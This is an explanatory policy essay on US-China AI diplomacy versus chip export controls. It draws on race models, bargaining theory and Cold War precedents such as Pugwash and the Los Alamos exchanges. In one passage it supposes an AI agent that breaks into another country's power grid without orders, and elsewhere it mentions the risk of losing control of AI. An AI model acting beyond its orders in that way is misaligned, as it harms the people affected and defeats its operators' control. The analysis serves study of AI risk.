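# US-China Talks on the Uses of AI: Is Their Absence a Greater Risk than China's Access to Computing Power?

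## What is being compared: contact between the two countries and access to AI chips

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the chips that run the most capable AI models, while official talks between the two countries about AI have been rare. On 15 April 2026 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that research dialogue with China was "glaringly missing" and was "probably the safest thing to do". He wanted the two sides to agree on what not to use AI for, and he also argued against the limits on chip sales. His remarks raise the question of whether the lack of such talks is a greater danger than Chinese access to computing power. Huang did not explicitly rank the two, so the ranking is an interpretation of his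 argument. When Patel asked how computing power that could run attacks on American software was not a weapon, Huang named dialogue as "number one" and an American lead as "number two", but he was listing remedies.

Nvidia had money at stake. The Star's *Nvidia's Huang says Mythos shows need for US-China AI dialogue* reported that Huang had spent the previous year pressing the Trump administration to relax the chip rules, and that in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, one of its less advanced AI chips, to Chinese customers. A commercial motive does not make the claim wrong, and the question remains even though Huang's time in the job ended when Nvidia announced his resignation in November 2026. Washington and Beijing also resumed official talks on AI during 2026, so even if the claim was right in April, it may not be in December.

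### Who sits in the room

Diplomats sort contacts of this kind into tracks according to who takes part. Track one is ordinary diplomacy, which the State Department's *Formal diplomacy* describes as government-to-government contact through formal channels such as written documents, meetings and summits. All the participants are serving officials. Only they can commit a government to anything, but they speak cautiously because whatever they say counts as their government's position.

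Track two diplomacy is unofficial contact between members of rival groups or nations who hope to ease a conflict. Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, coined the term in 1981, as Fraser recounts in *Track Two Diplomacy* (2012). The participants in US-China track two talks on AI have been scholars, technical experts, retired officers and former officials. They can compare definitions, simulate a crisis on paper and draft text, but they cannot make decisions that bind a government.

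In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials attend in a private capacity alongside outside experts. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), this lets officials go beyond their talking points and test an idea before it enters the official process. What they say does not commit their governments. Fraser also uses the term to cover people who hold no office but attend under something close to instructions from their government. A meeting's label therefore does not reliably show how close its participants are to power. Peter Jones similarly writes in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that some participants have no link to official life, while others hold no post but are very close to their governments.

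Track two talks let governments disown whatever is discussed. R. David Edelman, a former US official, takes part in a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has run with Tsinghua University in Beijing for about seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he explained that such a group explores ideas rather than policies and leaves governments with "total deniability". Suppose an American scholar proposes that neither country let AI choose targets in a certain kind of strike. Because nobody with authority proposed it, Washington can drop the idea without retracting anything, and Beijing can reject it without turning down the US president. For the same reason, neither government can rely on what the group agrees.

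So the ideas need a way to reach government. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* described how one American group handled this in May 2024. Its members met Pentagon officials before they flew out and planned to meet them again on their return. One participant, a former official, spoke of debriefing old colleagues over a beer and hoped the Chinese side did the same. Track two talks offer little more assurance than that.

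### What compute does, and what the controls cover

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It depends on how many chips they have and how good the chips are.

During training, chips repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The total amount of calculation, called training compute, is roughly the number of chips times the speed of each times the hours they run. A developer whose chips are half as fast can reach the same total by using twice as many, if it can get, power and connect them, or by running them twice as long. More training compute has tended to yield more capable models, so lawmakers have used it as a yardstick. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act relies on a training threshold, which the Act sets at 10²⁵ operations.

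Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes compute every time, so the supply of chips limits how many copies can work at once. Patel told Huang that a million AI hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand. Someone who downloads an openly released model, or steals a closed one, doesn't have to train it but still needs chips to run it in bulk. Chips also affect how well each copy performs, because a model does better when it reasons for longer or makes many attempts at a problem. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), this sometimes takes about as much compute as a small training run. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites an estimate that inference uses four times as much compute as training, with inference's share likely to grow.

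Chinese access to AI chips still matters after a Chinese laboratory has trained a strong model, because running the model (inference) also requires chips. The early American rules did far less to limit inference than training, a weakness that ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* criticised.

Those rules are export controls, which forbid the sale of certain technology abroad or require a licence for it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes them. For AI, they cover advanced chips, the fast memory used with them and the machines that make both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). They also restrict sales to listed companies such as Huawei and cover some foreign goods made with American technology. Older generations of chip technology remain largely open to trade.

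How strict a control is depends on how BIS treats licence applications. The law firm Pillsbury noted that in January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for certain AI chips bound for China and began judging applications case by case. Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China by renting time on them in a third country. BIS (2026) issued a rule in November to restrict this, describing the hardware as "super intelligence (SI)" chips, the Trump administration's current term for what others call AI chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going into data centres that supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China.

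### What "dialogue between AI researchers" could mean

Huang said that American and Chinese AI researchers had to talk, and in his next sentence he said that the two sides should agree on what not to use AI for. Researchers can talk to each other, but whether they can make such an agreement depends on what sort he had in mind.

The most modest form of researcher dialogue is scientists sharing findings about safety, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities or keep it from acting against instructions. Some of this already happens publicly. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. On AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American authors and has remained so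 since, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Joint papers are weak evidence of the contact Huang wanted, since they contain only what their authors are free to publish, but they do show that the two research communities had not stopped speaking.

Sharing safety work has its own dangers, because some safety methods also make models more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which improves both its behaviour and its performance. Tests of whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons can also reveal secrets. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can more safely work together on shared protocols and on verification, the means by which one side checks that the other keeps an agreement.

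A second activity is drafting use limits, which are agreements not to use AI for a stated purpose, such as deciding on a nuclear launch. Writing one takes expertise, because a ban on "autonomous weapons" is worthless if the two sides mean different machines by the phrase. DefenseScoop reported that the Americans and Chinese in the group that later met in Thailand had this problem around 2020, while working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for such weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, recalled that the two sides talked past each other until they put their definitions in print. The code was the group's own, and neither military had to follow it.

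Only officials can turn a draft into a commitment. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a commitment that a conference of scientists could not have made. Officials also have to set up any incident channel, a standing line on which one government can warn the other of a serious event involving an AI system. US officials announced plans for one before the September 2026 summit in Washington, but the summit closed without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Such a channel works only if both sides answer it. The two countries already have a military hotline, but US officials have complained that China often does not pick up, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*.

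Evidence about one of these activities therefore shows little about the others. For example, a rise in joint papers would not show that either government had accepted a limit, and a presidential statement on a limit would not show that engineers had found a way to check compliance with it.

### Two senses of "a larger risk"

People who call one risk larger than another may mean that it will do more harm if nothing changes. Analysts usually measure this as expected harm, which is the chance of a bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. Others may mean that the risk deserves further effort first, because the same amount of work would prevent more harm there. These two meanings can lead to opposite answers about which risk is larger.

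In an invented example, an analyst puts the chance of a disaster caused by Chinese access to compute at 10%, with damage of 1,000 points. A disaster caused by a lack of contact between the two countries, perhaps a military clash after a misread AI failure, is less likely, at 2%, but twice as damaging. The US government has one spare team of twenty people. If the team pursues chip smugglers, the chance of the first disaster drops only to 9.7%, because some buyers find other routes. If it prepares talks that produce a working incident channel, the chance of the second drops to 1.5%.

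| | Expected harm if nothing changes | Expected harm after the team's work | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese access to compute | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| Missing contact | 40 | 30 | 10 |

Access to compute is by far the larger risk in the first sense, but the lack of contact is the larger risk in the second. This result depends on how well the talks go. If Beijing sends nobody with authority and the team's work reduces the 40 only to 39, access to compute is the larger risk in both senses.

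The figure of 100 is the harm that remains with the chip rules in force. Without them it might be 160, so the case for repeal depends on those 60 points, not on the 3 that an extra team would save. Huang wanted both more dialogue and looser rules. His position requires two separate claims, that further talks would achieve a lot and that the existing limits achieve little, and evidence for the first does not support the second. He did make the second claim, telling Patel that China already had more than enough compute to do the things Patel feared. Patel answered that there was no threshold and that any additional compute helps. They were disagreeing about how much harm the limits prevent, which a view on the value of talks does not settle.

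### How each policy affects the other

The two efforts are not independent, although the table presents them that way. By May 2026, the United States was using export controls to slow Chinese AI while its officials increasingly saw a need for shared rules on how to deploy the technology, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026).

Chip limits can make the talks harder. Bucknall and colleagues note that the controls have affected cooperation on AI between the two countries. In September 2026 Beijing accused Washington of following a "Cold War playbook" to hold Chinese AI down, according to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who has taken part in track two talks on AI, said in the Republic World article that China probably hopes the United States will keep AI governance separate from technological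 containment. Talks can also weaken the limits, because a safety exchange that passes on a better training method reduces the lead that the chip rules are meant to protect.

The limits may also give Washington something to trade. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS dropped its licence requirements for chip-design software in July 2025 after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. The deal did not cover AI safety, and some former US officials objected to trading away national security decisions for commercial concessions. But it shows that Beijing will make concessions to have a control lifted.

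Such effects can reverse a ranking that seemed secure. If the team in the example cuts the harm from chip access by 3 points, but its raids lead Beijing to cancel a round of talks, which adds 5 points to the harm from missing contact, the government ends up 2 points worse off.

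## How missing contact could cause a race or a miscalculation

The example above used an invented number for the harm from missing contact. Two lines of research explain how such harm could arise. Political scientists have studied why states that do not want a war still arm against each other and sometimes fight. Since 2013, a smaller group of researchers has built mathematical models of races to develop a dangerous technology. Both lines of research give reasons to talk, but also reasons to expect that some talks would achieve nothing and others would speed up a race.

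### Rivals that want only to be safe

Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself leave other states less secure, a problem that political scientists call the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) traced it to the absence of any authority above governments that could enforce their promises to each other. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open. The same navy could raid German coasts and cut off German colonies, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever the British intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British objected that its only possible purpose was to attack them. Jervis thought the British were right about the German fleet but failed to see that their own navy threatened Germany.

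Jervis had already described where this can lead in a 1976 book, in what he called the spiral model. One state arms because it is afraid, a second arms in reply, and the first takes the reply as proof of hostility. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* summarises the model as showing that states that seek only security can still drive each other into competition. The spiral runs faster when leaders assume that their own good intentions are obvious. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson quoted the Bible ("The guilty flee when no man pursueth") in agreeing with a senator's suggestion that only a would-be aggressor need fear the NATO treaty.

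Some researchers think a spiral over AI is beginning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). It warns that China may still feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed.

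Whether talking can stop a spiral depends on what each side wants most. Jervis used two games to show this. In the stag hunt, hunters who work together catch a stag, but a hunter who doubts the others leaves to chase a rabbit. Everyone's first choice is to cooperate, so reassurance is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by arming while the other holds back, so a side that is sure the other will hold back still gains by arming, at least if the two meet only once.

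*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence resembles the stag hunt, a game in which each side does best to cooperate if the other does, because racing raises the danger to both countries of losing control of the technology. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race or pause, and their choices depend on how bad they expect each outcome to be. A government that thinks the danger is small has little reason to pause even if its rival does. Scientific exchanges about the danger could therefore matter more than exchanges of goodwill, since they might change whether each government thinks it would be better off pausing if its rival did.

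Reassurance can also backfire when the other government wants more than security. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as having limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Jervis judged that this policy, which would have suited a Germany that wanted only security, helped destroy Europe.

### Why governments that understand the costs still fight

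Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that fear alone does not explain a war. Because fighting is costly, there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to it. Suppose two states dispute $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If both put their chance of winning at one half, war is worth $30 to each, and both would do better with any split that gives each side more than $30. If both are certain of winning, each expects $80 from a war, and no split of $100 can give both that much. They could resolve their conflicting estimates by comparing what they know, so Fearon asked what stops them.

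One obstacle is that governments hold private information and have reasons to misrepresent it. In 1904 Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own untested army. It could not just tell the Russians this, because they had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A government with an AI model that can break into a rival's networks would have the same difficulty. To prove the threat, it would have to reveal some of the weaknesses it had found, and the rival would repair them.

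The other obstacle is that a state may be unable to make a binding promise. A state that is growing stronger can promise to make no new demands later, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong. Its rival may then prefer to fight early because, in Fearon's account, it fears the peace it would have to accept once the other state is strong. This can happen even when the two sides understand each other perfectly, so more conversation would not remove the problem.

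*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post that applies Fearon's argument to AI, treats this inability to commit as the larger of the two dangers. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the case in which other governments fear that the United States will use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The United States could promise not to, but the gains from breaking that promise might far exceed any penalty, and the people in charge, or their aims, might change.

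Patell and Guest still think reassurance is possible, because a real adversary would not know whether AI can give one country such an advantage, whether the United States would get there first, or whether it would then abuse its position. If the adversary gave each step a probability of one half, assuming the earlier steps had happened, it would see a one in eight chance of the outcome it fears. If diplomacy halved only the probability it assigned to American abuse, that chance would fall to one in sixteen. This might be enough to make an attack look foolish, even if the adversary were still far from trusting the United States.

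### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such statements can still convey information, but only imprecisely if the speaker and listener want different things.

An invented case shows how a vague report can be credible when an exact one is not. A laboratory's lead over a rival is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months. The rival wants to know the true figure, and the laboratory wants it to believe a figure one month too high. An exact report would not be credible, because the laboratory would always add a month and the rival would always discount it. If the laboratory instead says only whether its lead is below or above four months, the rival will guess the middle of the reported range, which is two months for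 the lower range and eight for the upper. A laboratory that is exactly four months ahead wants the rival to believe five, which is equally far from both guesses. With a smaller lead it prefers the lower guess and with a larger lead the higher one, so it has no reason to lie. Dividing the report into more than two ranges would give it one. If the laboratory wanted to exaggerate by three months or more, even the two-range report would fail.

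MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that a speaker can reveal everything when the two sides want the same thing, but when their interests are directly opposed, the listener learns nothing from what the speaker says. The interests of the United States and China fall between these extremes, and how closely they align depends on the subject. The two countries compete to have the better AI models, but neither gains from a nuclear launch triggered by a faulty program.

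Fearon found that if a state bargaining with an enemy loses nothing by announcing which interests it would fight for, it will choose whichever announcement wins the most concessions. Its opponent will therefore ignore the announcement, and the risk of war will not change. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German government had already discounted such warnings; three days earlier its foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany and Russia had plenty of contact, but it did not prevent the miscalculation.

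A government can make its words more believable by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance or staking its leader's reputation. Some of these steps make war more likely. A public promise about AI is less dangerous, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking one made to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country gained by it. Fearon allowed one exception, when the same parties deal with each other often enough on similar matters that each has a reputation for honesty to lose. This favours regular meetings over occasional ones.

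### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models why developers might cut corners on safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

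A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the gap between them. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake only by going below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the laggard, since that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore holds back as long as

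(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it sets its safety level at the smaller of 1 and Δ/e. The chance of disaster is one minus that level.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. A more careful leader would lose, because the laggard would gain more by racing than by standing aside. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, for example, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.3, which would give it almost three times the 0.1 it would get by standing aside.

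| | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Half the enmity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Twice the lead | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Lead and enmity both up by a quarter | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 75% |

Talks that build trust lower enmity (e), and chip limits that slow the trailing side increase the lead (Δ). Only the ratio of the two matters, so the formula alone doesn't show which policy is better. Chip limits that lengthen the lead by a quarter leave the ratio unchanged if they also raise enmity by a quarter, and so do talks that reduce enmity by a quarter but leak enough information to shorten the lead by a quarter.

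Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that enmity in this sense can be high because two states are old rivals or because losing would badly damage the loser's security. Friendlier relations affect only the rivalry. Losing becomes less dangerous only if the likely winner accepts a believable limit on how it will use its AI, which is closer to the agreement Huang wanted. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest sharing technology to reduce enmity, but in a race between two teams that would shrink the lead as well.

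The percentages are not forecasts. The model measures the lead on the same scale as safety, so nobody can enter an estimate of the US lead in months. It leaves out chips and runs for a single round, so it cannot show a laggard that is cut off from foreign chips building its own and catching up later. It also leaves out theft, deliberate misuse and war, and it assumes that only the winner can cause the disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this last assumption and found that the danger rises, because each side gets less from its own precautions, and takes fewer of them, when a rival's carelessness can ruin everyone anyway.

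### When knowing more makes the race worse

Armstrong and colleagues found that rivals who know more about each other can take more risks, contrary to a natural argument for dialogue, that such knowledge calms them. Their model draws each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and µ, and a large µ means that capability counts for more than cutting corners. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 4, their equations give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is about 8% if each knows only its own capability, and about 23% if both know everything. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts corners to stay in front. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners only when it is weak, so the winner will have cut corners only if both teams are weak, which is less common.

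The order can reverse when enmity is lower and corner-cutting matters more. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is about 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both teams' capabilities are public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues qualified the result by adding luck to the model. In the earlier model the team with the higher score always wins, but in theirs a number m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a small advantage counts. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows without limit the results match the formula above. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous only once m passes about 6. At that point a team ahead by 0.1 wins roughly 65% of the time. In less decisive races public knowledge is safer, mainly because a team that learns it is far behind stops taking risks to catch up.

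Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate how accurate information about a rival can prevent a race or start one. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that race. But the launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957, gave the Americans accurate information and started a race, because it showed them that their rival was only slightly ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to fit their model, so the cases make the model plausible but don't test it.

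Which effect would dominate for AI depends on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with late stages of research and with fast, predictable progress. In 2023, they cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away and warned against hype. That part is now out of date, and by their reasoning the change since then moves AI towards the conditions in which it is dangerous for close rivals to know exactly how they compare.

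A safety warning can also reveal how far a developer has progressed. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement alerted competitors to the model's existence as well as warning defenders. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a rival that hears a verified warning and decides whether to hurry its own research. Suppose hurrying brings the rival a gain of 10 if the sender has made a real advance and 4 if it has not, and a loss of 7 in either case once the danger is confirmed. The rival will hurry if it thinks an advance is at least 50% likely, even though it fully believes the warning.

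Laboratories with the most to lose from pursuit therefore stay silent more often. Ding finds that they give more warnings if an outside body rewards them for doing so, but that in a wide range of cases each warning is then more likely to set off a burst of research. Warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident when a laboratory's only motive for giving them is to prevent one. Adding a narrower, confidential way to report makes each public warning less provocative. Ding's argument is theoretical and concerns companies, and Ding accepts that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed a competitor's plans.

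### What different kinds of talk could do

Talks about intentions are most likely to succeed when both governments would prefer to hold back if they could trust each other. Jervis proposed inspections, which warn each side if the other changes course, and splitting a large bargain into many small exchanges, which limits the loss from any one betrayal. Washington and Beijing could agree on one limit on how AI is used and see how it held before attempting another. Such talks do much less to solve the commitment problem, because a sincere negotiator cannot guarantee what a successor will do.

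Disclosing capabilities is risky. It helps if one side has badly overestimated the other, as the Americans did with Soviet missiles, but it does harm if it shows two hostile rivals that they are almost level. *The IAEA Solution* suggests that the laggard agree not to pursue the dangerous technology and that the leader share other technical discoveries in return. In the race model, this would make losing less harmful while preserving the lead.

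Sharing safety methods is different from sharing capabilities, because a good method lets a team be careful while giving up less speed. *Racing to the Precipice* does not include this effect, but its formula is easy to extend. If each unit of safety slows both teams only half as much, the leader's safety level doubles. In the starting example, the risk falls from 75% to 50%, the same drop as from halving enmity. But if the shared method also made models more useful and halved the lead, the risk would return to 75%.

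Under the extended formula, the risk would fall further, to about 33%, if the leader kept the method to itself, because safety that takes less effort would act as an additional lead. This result counts against sharing, but it holds only if the laggard cannot cause a disaster. If a careless laggard can also cause one, which seems more realistic for AI, there is a reason to make its work safer too.

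Words alone are most likely to help in a crisis that neither side wanted. Suppose an AI agent that one country operates breaks into the other's power grid without orders. Both governments would like to avoid a war over it, so a message that it was an accident can be informative, although a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. The claim becomes more believable if it comes with something an attacker would not provide, such as the agent's records or help in shutting it down. An incident channel could deliver these quickly, if somebody answers it. The other side also needs time to consider the message. Jervis observed that states which can survive a surprise attack need not react to the first ambiguous sign of danger, so an incident channel would be more useful to two countries whose power grids and military networks could withstand the first hour of an attack.

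## What talks between rivals achieved before AI, 1955 to 2023

Most of the evidence on whether contact between rivals works predates AI. In the Brookings interview about today's track two talks, Edelman cited the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow could at times discuss their security despite their hostility. Such precedents are hard to interpret because governments tend to allow more contact when relations are already improving. A treaty that follows a series of meetings may be partly a result of them, or better relations may have produced both. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022), a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rani thinks this makes the effect of unofficial talks very hard to measure statistically. The alternative is to reconstruct individual cases and ask what would probably have happened without the talks.

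### Soviet scientists and the treaty on missile defence

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on the dangers of nuclear war. It inspired a meeting in 1957, funded by the businessman Cyrus Eaton, in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Leading scientists came from the United States, the Soviet Union, their allies and the non-aligned countries, at a time when Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity to discuss nuclear policy with each other. The Pugwash Conferences have continued ever since. The Soviet government hoped to use the meetings for propaganda and tried, with mixed success, to control its delegates.

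Rani examined the case of anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. By the early 1960s some American scientists thought that these defences would make both countries less safe. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds enough interceptors to stop 300. The other can restore its threat by building 300 more warheads, so the defences speed up the arms race. They also help an attacker more than a defender. Interceptors that can stop 300 warheads are little use against 1,000, but if their owner strikes first and destroys 700 of its rival's warheads, they can stop the rest. Once both countries have such defences, each has a reason to strike first in a crisis.

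The Americans worked out this argument themselves, then tried to persuade Soviet scientists of it at the Pugwash conferences and in smaller meetings that grew out of them. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, and two Americans who knew him credited the change to informal meetings in between. Physics Today's *Arms control physics* names two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, who later helped persuade their government. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites. They cut the limit to one in 1974, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

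There is good evidence that the meetings changed the minds of some Soviet scientists. A group formed later within the Soviet Academy of Sciences recalled, in a letter to the Federation of American Scientists, that American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defences would be futile. The federation's chairman at the time described the letter in *Physics Today*. It is harder to show that the scientists then persuaded their government. In *Unarmed Forces*, the standard work on the subject, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that they did. The scientists had access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and his prime minister, and the Soviet government later gave the same reasons for limiting missile defences. Evangelista's publisher acknowledges that many observers consider the influence of Pugwash and similar movements negligible,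 though that judgement is mainly about how the Cold War ended.

Rani accepts much of this account but identifies several weaknesses in it. Almost no record survives of what the scientists told Soviet leaders, who could have heard the same argument from American officials and may have repeated it only because it appealed to the Americans. Brezhnev also wanted an arms control success, and if his advisers had already decided that missile defence would not work, he gave up very little by limiting it. Rani thinks it about equally likely that this was the main reason for the limits and that the scientists' warnings were crucial. The timing is also a reason for caution. In June 1967, three years after the leading Soviet delegate had begun to accept the argument, the US defence secretary put it to the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin, one of the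 two most powerful men in the Soviet Union, angrily rejected it.

A doctoral researcher in arms control, commenting on Rani's work, pointed out that a case chosen for its success is a poor guide to how such talks usually turn out. Rani replied that the aim was to find out how much talks can achieve at best. Even in this case, the gains were limited. Rani doubts that Pugwash had much effect on the accompanying agreement on offensive missiles, and thinks missile defence turned out to be something of a side issue in the arms race.

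The Americans at Pugwash succeeded partly because they offered an argument rather than a promise. A Soviet physicist did not have to trust the United States to work out that simple countermeasures could defeat an interceptor. Years of acquaintance also made it easier to believe that the Americans sincerely thought the limits would serve Soviet interests. Rivals could convince each other in the same way that, for example, a certain method of training AI models makes them hard to control, if each side could test the claim.

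### American and Chinese weapons laboratories

Contact between American and Chinese nuclear scientists is a closer parallel to an exchange on AI. The American laboratories held secrets, and the Chinese scientists were behind and wanted to learn. The fullest account is *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and helped start its formal exchanges with China, so he knows them well but has a stake in their reputation.

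In July 1978 Los Alamos received twelve Chinese scientists at the request of a committee based at the US National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government. One of them, Yang Fujia, had little-known ties to China's weapons programme and later arranged American visits to China. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to see China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur, and he brought back rock for the laboratory to analyse. Five more Americans went in 1990, three of them with links to US intelligence. According to AFSA, the association of American diplomats, what such visitors learned about the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely.

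The formal programme dates from July 1994, when the State Department asked the Energy Department to establish it (Prindle, *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, 1998). Hecker had hoped for broad cooperation in basic science, but officials from six government bodies supervised the exchanges and limited them to subjects such as guarding nuclear material, export controls and treaty verification. Workshops began in 1996. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to protect and keep track of nuclear material. Hecker believes that the cooperation as a whole greatly improved security at Chinese nuclear sites.

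The visits did not make the Chinese programme transparent. In October 1994, while Hecker was touring China's main weapons laboratory, his hosts carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur without telling him.

The exchanges collapsed in 1999. A House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox had been investigating whether two American satellite companies had helped China's missile programme. It also looked into nuclear spying because a Chinese informant had brought the CIA documents in 1995 with details of the W-88, a modern American warhead. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats adopted its report unanimously, according to the Congressional Research Service. When the public version appeared in May 1999, Cox said China had secret information about every nuclear weapon in the American arsenal, according to Physics World's *US nuclear labs step up security* (1999). China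 denied stealing any nuclear secrets, according to the Arms Control Association.

A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah had already reviewed the evidence for the director of central intelligence. It confirmed that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying and thought this had probably sped up Chinese work. But it concluded that China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also advised the government to assess the value of contacts between the laboratories, which might help with weapons safety and non-proliferation.

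Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues were harsher in a Stanford study, which concluded that some of the Cox Report's facts were wrong and a number of its conclusions unwarranted. Marco Di Capua, a co-author of the study, argued in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* that elaborate controls had governed the exchanges from the beginning. The FBI suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, of espionage, but prosecutors never charged him with it. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

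China probably did not learn about the W-88 through the formal programme, because the first workshops took place a year after the informant delivered the documents. The dates do not rule out a leak through the visits of the previous 17 years, and nobody has shown publicly where the information came from.

Hecker himself describes another harm to security, which is easier to establish. In his view, Chinese scientists were less interested in particular warheads than in how American laboratories worked, including how they drew on universities and checked computer models against experiments. China later rebuilt its own weapons laboratory along similar lines, with help from scientists who had trained in the West. Secrecy rules could not prevent this, because little of what the Chinese scientists learned was secret. Visits between AI laboratories would carry the same risk, since a guest who sees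 no confidential code can still learn how a successful team organises its research.

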